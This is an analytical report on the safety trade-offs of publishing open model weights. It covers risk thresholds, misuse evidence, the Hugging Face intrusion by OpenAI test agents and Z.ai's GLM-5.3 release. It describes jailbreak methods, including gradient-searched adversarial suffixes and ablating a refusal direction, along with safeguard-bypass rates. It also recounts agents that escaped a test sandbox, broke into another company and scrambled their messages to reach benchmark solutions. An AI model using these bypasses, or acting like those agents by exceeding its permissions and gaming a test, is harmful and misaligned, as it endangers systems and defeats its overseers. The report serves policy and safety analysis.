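| Class | What they can do |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run the model with existing software and use published tricks to get around its refusals |
| Skilled developers | Fine-tune or edit the model on a single machine with public tools |
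| Professional teams | Retrain the full model and build capable agents around it |
| Well-resourced actors | Improve the model with expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to a developer's |

A developer that publishes weights cannot control which groups of people use them. The attacker in OpenAI's test had roughly the resources of a professional team, or somewhat more, but the results also indicate what ordinary users might be able to do later, once such a team shares its altered model.

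These classes rank people mainly by their skill and resources in AI, which can be misleading. An experienced virologist who knows nothing about machine learning counts as an ordinary user, but may be far more dangerous with a good biology model than a skilled programmer would be.

Zhang's scheme separately describes an adversary's technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time. Zhang argues that developers should fix this description before they test a model, much as medical researchers register their plans before a trial. Otherwise a company could find that its model gives experts little help and report that it is safe, even though it helps novices a great deal. The company could also make the opposite mistake, because a novice may lack the knowledge to use an answer that would save an expert months.

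### Should the threshold be lower for open weights?

A risk threshold is the point beyond which a developer considers a risk unacceptable. Tse and colleagues use four dimensions to set it. The deployment environment includes where people run the model and under what oversight. The threat source is whoever or whatever could cause the harm, including criminals, careless users and faults in the model. The enabling capability is what the model can do that makes the harm possible. Societal resilience is how well society can prevent, withstand and recover from it.

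A release crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what resilience can absorb. The same model could be too dangerous to release one year and acceptable the next if, for example, every company that sells synthetic DNA began checking orders for dangerous sequences. But weights cross borders, and an attacker can look for the country with the weakest checks, so average resilience is probably the wrong measure.

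Tse and colleagues give no formula for combining the four dimensions and recommend an overall judgement, which is understandable because nobody has good numbers for most of them. But two careful developers could then reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and an outsider would find it hard to tell which was wrong. Tse and colleagues also leave out the risk of people losing control of AI systems, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases it.

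Their most important claim about thresholds is that an open-weight model should cross the line at a lower level of capability than a closed one. A simple calculation shows when this is right. Let D be the harm a model would cause if nobody restrained its users, s the share of that harm that gets past the developer's controls, and L the most harm the developer is willing to accept. The release is acceptable if

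s × D ≤ L

For published weights, s is close to 1, so D must be no greater than L. If a closed developer's controls let through a fifth of the harm, s is 0.2 and D can be five times L. If they let through four fifths, D can be only 1.25 times L. The claim is correct whenever hosted controls work, but the size of the difference depends on how well they work.

That probably varies a lot between threats. A closed image service can block most requests for sexual pictures of real people without inconveniencing many other users. Searches for software flaws are harder to police because, as Kapoor and colleagues note, security staff make the same requests as attackers. So the threshold for open models should be much lower for sexual pictures of real people, and perhaps only somewhat lower for finding software flaws. A closed developer that lets customers fine-tune its model also has a higher s.

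How far to lower the threshold for an open model also depends on how the developer measures capability. Tse and colleagues recommend testing an open model for the most that a well-resourced actor could get out of it, and a closed model as customers use it. The open model's result then already reflects the fact that people can remove its safeguards, and a developer that also lowered the threshold for that reason would count the same danger twice. The framework avoids this by applying the lower threshold to the model "as released", before anyone has altered it. After a worst-case test like OpenAI's, a smaller reduction is enough, because it only has to account for a closed developer's ability to monitor customers and close accounts. If the developer tests both models without refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss and o3 in biology, the full reduction still applies.

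Tse and colleagues also suggest that how much an open model is tested should depend on how it compares with the closed frontier, with the strictest tests for models that exceed it and lighter ones for models well below it. This saves effort on releases that add little, but the baseline rises as closed models improve. A model skilled enough to help someone build a weapon is dangerous even if closed models are far ahead. An open model that trails the frontier by a year in 2027 could still be stronger than any model that existed in early 2026.

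### The record of harm so far

The strongest evidence of harm from open models concerns image generation. Casper and colleagues, citing the Internet Watch Foundation among others, report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Offenders train a general image model further for this purpose and share the result.

People made fake sexual images before these models existed, so the added danger again depends on what earlier tools could do. Photo editing programs could produce such images, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram used older techniques to make more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Kapoor and colleagues argue that open models added something new, because someone can tune one to depict a particular person and then pass it on to people with no technical skill. Many open image models run on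 a phone or laptop, while developers of closed ones can block these requests on their own service.

Kapoor and colleagues think it is now impossible to stop these image models from spreading, but that platforms and the police can still act against specialised versions and the images themselves. Frontier language models still need expensive servers, so the image models are a better guide to what happens once an ability is cheap to run than to the immediate effect of publishing a model like GLM-5.3.

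The evidence for language models is weaker. Besides the thousands of versions with safeguards disabled, Casper and colleagues cite research that found versions trained for malicious tasks. This shows that the tools exist and that someone wanted them, but not how much harm they have done. People also download models with refusals removed because they want to write violent fiction, do research or avoid the annoyance of being refused. Kapoor and colleagues found advertisements on criminal markets for AI tools that supposedly find software flaws, but could not tell whether the tools used open models.

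Criminals use closed models too. Wallace and colleagues cite OpenAI's reports of attackers who used language models to write phishing messages and malicious code. According to Bengio and colleagues, security analyses by AI companies also indicate that criminals and groups associated with governments use AI tools in cyberattacks. Keeping weights private has not prevented misuse, though it has allowed developers to discover some of it and close the accounts. Bengio and colleagues find many documented cases of AI being used for scams, fraud, blackmail and intimate images, but little systematic data on how common or severe such cases are.

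### What nobody can count without monitoring

Known cases don't show whether people misuse open or closed language models more, because nobody knows what share of misuse is detected for either kind. Suppose investigators know of 200 serious cases involving closed models and 20 involving open ones. If developers of closed models detect one case in five, the true number for closed models is 1,000. If outsiders trace one open-model case in a hundred, the true number for open models is 2,000, but if they trace one in ten, it is only 200.

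Abuse imagery is easier to study because investigators can collect the images and often find the communities that share the models. A phishing message provides no comparable evidence, and an attacker who used a model to find a flaw in a program may leave no sign that AI was involved.

Even complete records of use would not be enough to work out the marginal risk, because it also depends on what people would have done without the model. A fraudster who wrote his messages with Kimi might otherwise have used a closed model, written them himself or given up. Researchers can partly estimate the difference a model makes with an uplift study, in which some participants attempt a task with the model and others with only the internet. Such a study can measure how much the model helps volunteers with a safe substitute for the real task, but not how many people would attempt the real one.

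A clean record is also weak evidence about rare disasters. Suppose three years pass without a known biological attack in which AI played a part. If such attacks happened at random, once a year on average, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in three years (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). The record would therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about one attack a year. It would be compatible with an average of one attack every twenty years, and a single successful attack could do more harm than all the fraud on record.

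The companies that host open models could provide some of the missing data. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could work with them on monitoring. If hosts and closed developers counted serious misuse in the same way and published cases per million requests, researchers could compare the two kinds of service. The figures would still leave out private servers, where a careful attacker would be most likely to run the model.

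## What are the safety arguments for publishing weights?

A release can prevent harm as well as cause it, and any harm it prevents lowers its marginal risk. People who favour open weights on safety grounds argue mainly that outsiders can examine the models, that defenders can use them, and that publication stops a few companies from controlling AI. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to US policymakers dated 24 July, makes all three points.

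### Outside scrutiny

The argument from scrutiny has three premises:

1. Developers miss some safety problems in their own models, or have reasons not to report them.
2. Outside researchers can find or explain some of these problems only if they have the weights.
3. What the researchers learn helps developers make models safer, including models whose weights stay private.

Few people dispute that developers miss problems, so the value of publishing weights depends more on what outsiders can do with them that they can't do through a hosted service. Customers of a hosted service can send text, read the answers and sometimes fine-tune the model. People with the weights can also inspect and change the model's activations, calculate how a small change in the input would affect the output, and remove refusals to see what the model can do without them. They can also keep an unchanged copy, so that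 another team can repeat the experiment after the developer has moved on to a newer model.

Zou, Wang and colleagues used this access in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). They looked for a string of characters s that, when added to a harmful request x, would make a model begin its answer with an agreeing phrase y, such as "Sure, here is". To find one, they minimised

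L(s) = −log p(y | x, s)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the agreeing phrase. The gradient of L indicates which changes to the string are likely to help, and calculating it requires the weights. The team found its strings on small open models and then tried them on closed ones. With several strings to try for each request, they got harmful answers to almost half of their test requests from GPT-4, but to only about 2% from Claude 2. Closed developers therefore learned about a weakness in their own products from research on other people's models.

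Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied thirteen open chat models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They averaged each model's activations over harmful requests and over harmless ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction r. If r̂ is that direction scaled to length 1, they could remove it from any activation h by calculating

h′ = h − (h · r̂) r̂

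After the researchers removed the direction, the models answered most of the harmful requests. When they added it instead, the models refused harmless requests too. The result helps explain why refusal training is so easy to undo, and it also provides a way to undo it with little compute and no fine-tuning.

Some safety research needs only a hosted service. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave malicious advice and expressed hostility to humans in conversations unrelated to programming. They found a weaker version of the effect in an open Qwen model. Explaining the effect required examining the models' internals, which outside researchers did with open models and OpenAI's researchers did with GPT-4o.

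The strongest objection is that publishing weights gives attackers the same access as researchers, while a developer could give researchers nearly everything they need without publishing. The developer could let vetted teams read activations and calculate gradients on its own computers, which would have been enough for the technical work in all three studies. Vetted researchers can also examine models that no developer would publish. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI engaged two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how its models had behaved, including an internal prototype it had never meant to release. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes their findings as the subject of an independent report.

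Supporters of open weights can reply that the developer still chooses the researchers and the terms, and can end the arrangement. Open weights also let more teams look for flaws. If each team has a 1% chance of finding a certain flaw within a year, twenty vetted teams have an 18% chance of finding it (1 − 0.99²⁰), while 500 teams have a 99% chance. This calculation exaggerates the advantage, because many teams look in the same places and a vetted team may be better than average. But vetting would probably exclude many students and newcomers, some of whom would have tried something the experts had not.

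A finding also has to lead to a repair, and open weights are harder to repair than open-source software. In their letter, the signatories compare the two, saying that in software transparency "can be more secure than obscurity". A programmer can often find a mistake by reading the source code and correct it by changing a few lines, but nobody can find a flaw in a model by reading its 744 billion numbers, and repairing it may take more training and a new round of tests. Copies of the old version stay in circulation even after the repair. So when outsiders find a serious flaw in an open model, the discovery may do more to improve the next model than to help the people already using this one.

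If only vetted researchers had access to the weights, they could still do most of the technical work, but with much less independence. That loss of independence is a good reason to want capable open models, though not necessarily the most capable ones. Zou and colleagues found their attack on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the largest model Arditi and colleagues studied had 72 billion. But some problems may appear only in stronger models, and older open models are a poor substitute for studying those.

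### Defence: what happened at Hugging Face

The argument from defence is that defenders need models they can run themselves. Attackers already use capable AI. Defenders can use it too, to find weaknesses and work out what an intruder has done, but a company that provides a closed model may block their requests because they look like an attacker's. For publishing weights to make people safer overall, defenders must also gain more from the weights than attackers do, which is the most doubtful part of the argument.

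The best-known case is the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026), dated 16 July, reports that an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the company's production systems. Hugging Face did not yet know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) identified the intruders as its own models. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to find and exploit software flaws. For the test, OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and left out the filters it normally runs alongside them. The models escaped the isolated test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions, and broke into its systems to get them.

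*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length from the technical timeline that Hugging Face published on 27 July. Hugging Face staff recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agent took from 9 to 13 July. The agent got into the company's internal network, but the only customer content it accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with ExploitGym and a similar benchmark.

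Hugging Face's language-model system for sorting security alerts flagged the intrusion. To find out what the agent had done, staff sent its commands and malicious code to frontier models through commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they "refused a large part of that work".

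The staff switched to GLM-5.2, which they ran on the company's own computers. They used it to reconstruct the sequence of events, list the credentials that the agent had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of days. The attacker's data, including the stolen credentials it contained, did not leave the company.

Much of the work was decoding the agent's messages, which it had cut into pieces, compressed and scrambled with a key, using an operation called XOR. Applying XOR again with the same key restores the original, (m ⊕ k) ⊕ k = m, so anyone who works out the key k can read every message m. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the staff found four times as many stolen secrets by decoding the messages as with a simple search of the logs.

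Hugging Face mentions using GLM-5.2 only to analyze the attack, but other accounts go further. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, wrote that the company had used it to detect the attack, and NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* says it helped contain the intrusion. The case is therefore good evidence that an open model can help investigators understand an attack, but not that it can stop one.

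The attack lasted more than four days. noze reports that several of Hugging Face's security systems detected signs of it, but that nobody connected them in time. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches an employee within minutes on any day of the week, which was probably a more important fix than the choice of model.

### Open weights or better access?

People have drawn different conclusions from the refusals. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that open models let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission". David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, concluded that American developers should stop limiting their models on tasks that Chinese models handle. That would support loosening safeguards on closed models rather than publishing weights. OpenAI responded by adding Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme,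 which gives vetted defenders models that refuse less.

Such programmes have improved since July. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, revised on 6 October, offers three levels of access. The lowest, Defense Access, covers incident response and malware analysis, the kind of work Hugging Face needed to do. Both individuals and organisations can apply, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

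A company would have to apply before an attack, because two days is a long time when the attack lasts four and a half. It would also have to pass an identity check and meet security requirements. Anthropic generally keeps the data that participants send, although some organisations are exempt. Anthropic warns that its safeguards may still block some permitted work, and OpenAI says its own may affect legitimate security work while it adjusts them. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

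A defender also has to persuade the provider to grant access, and the strongest models are the hardest to get. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. In early June Anthropic extended access to more than 200 companies and governments. These run many important systems, but they are a tiny share of the organisations that attackers can reach.

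Vetted access would probably have solved Hugging Face's immediate problem if the company had arranged it beforehand and the safeguards had recognised the work. An open model let staff start at once and keep stolen credentials on their own machines, which vetted access allows less reliably. Hugging Face recommends having a capable model ready to run in-house before an attack, but adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". A sensible security team would arrange both vetted access to a hosted model and an open model it can run itself.

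The case is weaker evidence that defenders need open models at the frontier. GLM-5.2 was good enough to decode the logs, even though it was several months behind the closed frontier in cyber capability and the intruders included a model more capable than anything OpenAI had released. Reading a record of an attack may be easier than carrying one out. If that holds generally, defenders could get much of the benefit from open models that developers publish after some delay.

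### Do defenders repair as fast as attackers search?

Attackers and defenders may not gain equally from having the same model. Suppose a software flaw becomes public. Without AI, attackers need 30 days to build a working attack and a hospital needs 40 days to install the fix, so the hospital is exposed for 10 days. With AI, the attackers need 2 days. The hospital still needs 20, because it has to test the fix and find a time to restart its machines, so it is now exposed for 18 days.

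Hugging Face's staff drew a similar lesson, writing that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*). Most of the agent's attempts failed, but it could immediately try another, and the defenders had to sift through all of them.

Defenders have advantages too, because they can examine their source code and settings before anyone attacks, and a repair in a widely used program protects everyone who installs it. While reviewing the incident, OpenAI's models found further flaws in Artifactory, the program they had exploited to reach the internet. Willison notes that the release notes for the repaired version credit OpenAI staff with finding eight flaws, but every company that uses Artifactory still has to install that version.

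Hugging Face could have fixed one of its worst weaknesses without a supplier's help. According to noze, a mistake in the settings had given a shared account administrator rights over several groups of servers, and the agent stole that account's credentials. A defender's agent could have looked for that mistake without time pressure. In computer security, the outcome seems to depend less on who has the better model than on whether defenders search for weaknesses before attackers do and act on what they find. Large technology companies will probably manage this, but a small hospital may not, even though it can download the same weights.

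Biology is a harder case for the argument. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raises this objection in his 27 July reply to the July letter. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. If so, giving everyone the same model would help attackers before it helped defenders.

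A defender of open weights can answer that developers should treat computer security and biology differently. If filtering removes dangerous knowledge of biology from a large model as well as it did in small experiments, a developer could publish a model that is useful for computer security and of little help with biological weapons. That would answer much of Amodei's objection, but nobody has yet shown that filtering works this well in frontier models.

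### The spread of power

The July letter's signatories also warn against concentrating advanced AI "behind a small number of closed models". Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Whoever controls the strongest AI models gains power over the people and institutions that depend on them.
2. If all strong models are hosted services, a few companies decide who may use them, for what and at what price.
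3. Anyone who has the weights and suitable computers can use a model without those companies' consent.
4. Publishing weights therefore spreads power, and it also keeps one company's failure from affecting everybody at once.

The danger of depending on one provider is real. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to block the distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after receiving reports that someone had got around Fable's cyber safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that the models were offline for nearly three weeks. A company running GLM-5.2 on its own server could have carried on working. (A government could forbid the use of an open model too, but it couldn't switch off the copies.)

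The most serious objection is that weights are useless without computers, and computers are at least as concentrated as models. But the cost of computing is manageable for one organisation. GLM-5.2 has the same base model as GLM-5.3, so it has about 744 billion parameters. noze reports that Hugging Face used a version Nvidia had compressed to four bits, or half a byte, per weight. This version takes up at least 372 gigabytes, which fits on four H200 processors with room left for the text being processed. Renting an eight-processor server at an assumed $3 per processor-hour costs $24 an hour, which is about $210,000 for a year but less than $3,000 for a five-day emergency.

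At these prices, a university, a city or a medium-sized company can afford to run a large open model, but few households can. A company with 10,000 processors can run 1,250 copies of a model that needs eight, while a university with one server can run only one. If power comes from having many agents at work, those who already own the most computers gain the most from publication. Amodei believes that AI naturally tends to concentrate economic power because training and serving powerful models takes so much computing, but he told Fortune (2026) that this did not mean only a handful of firms would survive.

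The processors themselves come largely from one supplier, Nvidia. A simple calculation shows why a shared supplier matters. Suppose an organisation can switch among n models, each of which is unavailable with probability p, and all of them need a component that is unavailable with probability q. The chance that it has no working model is

q + (1 − q)pⁿ

With five independent models and p = 1%, the second term is about one in ten billion. If q is 0.1%, the organisation is left without a model about one time in a thousand, almost entirely because of the shared component, so a sixth model would make practically no difference.

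Supporters of open weights can reasonably reply that choosing an open model removes dependence on the developer without adding dependence on chip suppliers, since closed models need those suppliers too. A processor that a company has bought also keeps working if Nvidia raises its prices or stops selling, much as downloaded weights keep working if the developer closes. Nvidia's position therefore threatens the company's future growth more than its present use, unless it rents its processors.

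An open model can also be a shared component. If thousands of companies run the same one, an attack that works on one copy may work on all of them, and no central operator can fix every copy at once. Users can keep running an old model, but they depend on a small group of developers for new ones, and most of the leading developers are Chinese.

Publishing weights also gives power to people who will abuse it. Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the strongest AI and use it for repression or lasting military superiority. He thinks it doesn't matter whether such a government publishes its models, since it could train the most dangerous one in secret. His argument holds for a country that can train its own frontier model, but a repressive government without strong developers could gain a lot from weights published by others.

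Open weights therefore limit the power of model developers more than that of the companies and governments that own the computers. The three weeks without Fable show why customers value this benefit, but publishing weights alone is unlikely to prevent a dangerous concentration of power.

### Who supports publication, and what they gain

Twenty-five companies and groups initially signed the July letter, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed and would gain most from a crackdown on open models. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories.

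| Party | July letter | Open Secure AI Alliance | Main commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Signed at launch | Launched it | Sells processors to those who train and run models |
| Microsoft | Signed at launch | Member | Rents out computers for open and closed models |
| Hugging Face | Signed at launch | Member | Distributes open models |
| Google and OpenAI | Signed within days | Not members | Sell closed models, and publish some open ones |
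| Anthropic | Did not sign | Not a member | Sells closed models |

The signatories acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets and tests, and to avoid "premature restrictions". They also defend distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, but accept that the law should deal with unlawful copying from closed models. Their safety case is sometimes incomplete. They are right that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, but this doesn't show that open models are safer.

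Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July to build and share open tools for finding and fixing security flaws. Nvidia names more than 100 partners and is contributing models, data and a framework that makes an agent's actions easier to test and audit. Hewlett Packard Enterprise is working on ways to verify an agent's identity, and IBM and Red Hat are working on digitally signed fixes. Microsoft is working on a system in which several agents look for exploitable flaws and prove that the flaws are real.

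Most of these tools could work with closed models too. NVIDIA itself points out that an agent's safety depends on permissions, logs and tests as well as on whether the weights are open. The alliance could therefore improve security considerably even if its political case for open frontier models were wrong. Its members want governments to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", but a model that helps both hospitals and criminals is an asset and a liability.

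In *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*, Shivam distinguishes between opposing a ban on open models and contributing to a shared defence. Through these two initiatives, Google and OpenAI have only opposed a ban. Signing the letter required little of them and helps protect their freedom to publish some models, such as Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss, while they sell access to their strongest ones.

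In his reply, Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and says that Anthropic has never advocated banning open weights. He argues that banning American businesses from using them would do nothing about criminals or hostile governments. He agrees with the signatories that open weights increase competition and give customers more control, but rejects the idea that they "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. The signatories had written only, about safeguards, that openness "may" be one of the most important paths to safety.

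Amodei makes three proposals instead:

- The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should stop smuggling. He expects this to limit what the Chinese government can build.
- It should act against distillation on an industrial scale, which he believes can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier.
- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to undergo safety tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Weaker models would be exempt.

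AI Central observes that these proposals match Anthropic's commercial position. Limits on chips and distillation would hold back competitors that offer cheaper models, and Axios reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The chip proposal would also reduce Nvidia's sales. On the other side, Nvidia sells more processors when more companies run their own models, and Palantir, another signatory, is building custom open-weight models with Nvidia for US government agencies.

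Both sides have such strong interests that the number of signatures is not much evidence about safety. Concessions that go against a company's interest are better evidence. Hugging Face declined to use its own case against the safeguards of closed models, although its business depends on open ones. Amodei opposed a ban that he acknowledged would have protected American AI companies from competition.

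Mandatory testing could still restrict open models, especially if testers remove a model's refusals first. Amodei wants testing to settle whether open models add risk, and mentions new training methods that might make them safer. He adds that testing would work only if it were global, so the Chinese government would need to take part. He thinks it might do so, because biological weapons made with AI would threaten China too.

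## How have developers decided whether and when to release?

So far, open-weight developers have mostly judged for themselves whether a model is safe enough to publish. They choose the tests, interpret the results and set the release date. One example is Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The company publicly held back the weights for safety reasons, then published them two weeks later.

### GLM-5.3: two weeks in August

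Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after testing the model and strengthening its safeguards. Selected partners got access first. Z.ai planned to reserve the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. By 18 August other customers could use the model through Z.ai's hosted service, as noze reported. Z.ai published the weights of the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash on 27 August and those of GLM-5.3 the next day.

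Z.ai waited because the model's hacking skill had grown faster than expected. In the model card, the description published with the weights, Z.ai calls this an "emergent" capability, which is only partly right. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the surprise was how much better the model became at turning flaws into working attacks. The two skills are closely related, so a developer that trains a model to find flaws should probably expect it to get somewhat better at exploiting them too.

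Z.ai published these scores, with Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 for comparison:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: trigger a known flaw | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: progress towards a working attack | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym: attacks completed in two hours, of 869 | 29 | 105 | 181 |
| ExploitGym: attacks completed in six hours, of 869 | 39 | 130 | 247 |

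Nobody had independently verified the scores when Z.ai announced them. It's also unclear which Anthropic model the last column describes. Reuters identifies it as Mythos 5, a version of Claude Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards, but the model card labels the same numbers "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)". If the card is right, a different model may have answered the requests that Fable's safeguards blocked, and the figures may understate what Mythos can do.

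The narrow lead on CyberGym means very little. The test has 1,507 tasks, so a lead of 0.7 percentage points is about ten tasks. Z.ai ran the test once, and the standard error for a score near 84% is √(0.84 × 0.16 / 1507), or about 0.9 points, which is larger than the lead. Scores also depend heavily on how much the tester tells the model about each flaw. In the CyberGym developers' experiments, GPT-4.1 solved 3.45% of the tasks with the least information and 17.12% with the most. Z.ai doesn't state in the notes on its card which level of information it used. On 18 August, noze found three older GLM models on the benchmark's public leaderboard, but not GLM-5.3.

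The ExploitBench result is more important. The test covers 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and gives partial credit for each step towards taking control. Anthropic later ran it and counted only complete attacks. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, an earlier model than Mythos 5. In July, US and UK government testers had found that Kimi K3, then one of the best open models, could not run code of its own choosing on any of the 41 tasks. The test conditions may have differed, but the contrast suggests that GLM-5.3 gave the public an ability that earlier open models had largely lacked.

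### The 2,436 vulnerabilities

On the day of the announcement, Z.ai also opened a public register of software flaws that it said its GLM models had found. By 18 August the register listed 2,436 findings in 269 open-source projects. noze reports that 1,097 were critical or high severity, while ilSoftware describes those same findings as medium to high severity.

The total is hard to interpret as a measure of GLM-5.3 because Z.ai credited its models in general and outside security groups submitted most of the findings. Clouditera Security submitted 1,364, and laboratories at Tsinghua and Nankai universities submitted another 537. These groups may have used GLM for nearly all of the work or as one tool among several.

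Only 53 findings were public, so outsiders could check about 2% of the total. Secrecy is normal while programmers prepare a fix, so it doesn't suggest that Z.ai invented the rest. But checking can shrink a list of possible flaws a great deal. In a search by the CyberGym team, 759 crashes led to only nine confirmed, previously unknown flaws. Z.ai's contributors may have checked their findings before submitting them, in which case far fewer would be ruled out.

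### What could change in two weeks?

Z.ai described three kinds of protection to Reuters: systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training that teaches the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training carries over to a private copy.

Z.ai has published little about what it changed between 14 and 28 August. The model card does not describe the hardening or include a safety evaluation. The cyber scores it lists are the same ones Z.ai announced two weeks earlier, so either the hardening left the model's hacking ability intact or Z.ai did not repeat the tests afterwards. Patrick Cornelißen, who covered the release for the German site KIberblick (2026), concluded that outsiders cannot judge what the delay achieved.

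Tests of the published model found little resistance to misuse. Irregular ran the official weights through its thirteen attack scenarios, and the model refused none of them, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). That result may partly reflect a deliberate choice, because Z.ai wanted the model to help with authorised security testing, and a simulated attack can look like authorised testing. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested the model's safeguards more directly in Anthropic's report, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Simple techniques got past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of their tests, and none of these techniques worked on Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so an independent replication would be valuable, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power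 can attempt one.

These tests cannot show whether the hardening helped, because nobody has published the same tests of the 14 August version. The closest comparison is with GLM-5.2, and CAISI found that its safeguards also allowed help with developing attacks. If Z.ai did make GLM-5.3 harder to misuse, it started from weak safeguards.

Better refusals would probably not have lasted. Anthropic's researchers weakened GLM-5.3's refusals by editing the weights directly, and according to Kumari the altered model could still do most of its normal tasks. Repeating the post-training without the hacking exercises might have protected the public for longer, but it would have taken time and probably made the model worse at programming.

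The delay could also have given defenders a head start, because some partners could look for flaws in their software before every attacker had the model. But two weeks is short for this purpose. Security researchers commonly give programmers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and less than a week into the delay, 2,383 of the register's findings were still confidential. Anthropic gave defenders longer when it restricted Mythos Preview to vetted organisations in April, about four months before GLM-5.3's weights became public. Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

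### A date or a condition

A period of testing before release is also useful because the developer can still change its mind. Suppose a model has a probability p of doing serious harm H if published. Testing would reveal the danger with probability q, and the developer would then cancel the release with probability w. Publication has a benefit B, and waiting has a cost c. Compared with publishing immediately, testing first is worth

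pqw(H − B) − c

Take p = 10%, q = 50%, H = 20 and B = 1. If the developer would certainly cancel a dangerous release, testing is worth 0.95 before the cost of waiting. If it would cancel only one time in ten, testing is worth less than 0.1. (The formula leaves out repairs and the defenders' head start, which can be worth something even if the developer never cancels.)

Z.ai gave a date for publishing the weights. None of the accounts of its announcement mentions a test result that would have made it cancel or wait longer, or a partner with the power to object. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", but Z.ai kept to its schedule. Z.ai had some reason to discount his warning because OpenAI sells competing models, but the episode still suggests that w was low.

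Waiting also cost Z.ai very little. During the delay, the company sold subscriptions to the model for $18 to $168 a month, while no other host could yet offer it from downloaded weights. The safety announcement also promoted the model's strength by inviting comparison with Mythos. Z.ai's shares still fell 3.6% that day, according to KrASIA, although by late June they had risen more than 2,000% since the company's stock market listing in January. None of this shows that the safety reason was false, but a two-week delay is weak evidence of how Z.ai would act if caution were expensive.

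Z.ai offered its smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, anonymously as "Ox Alpha" on OpenRouter and other platforms before officially releasing it. In one of Anthropic's tests, Flash combined two publicly known flaws into a working attack, with 20 minutes of human attention and about $20 worth of model use. This was easier than discovering new flaws, because Flash had public information about both, but it's roughly what an attacker would do to people who have not yet installed an update. Delaying the largest model's release protects those people only if the smaller one cannot do the same work.

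### The three zones

In the framework that Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones by the risk that remains after the developer applies its safeguards.

| Zone | Risk | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after others have modified the model | Publish the weights, with documentation and some monitoring of their effects |
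| Yellow | Tolerable only with further protection by the developer and hosting platforms | Restrict access or release in stages, for example through a hosted service or to vetted researchers |
| Red | Unacceptable, because the model has crossed a "red line" in a field such as cyberattacks or biology | Suspend or postpone release and evaluate again |

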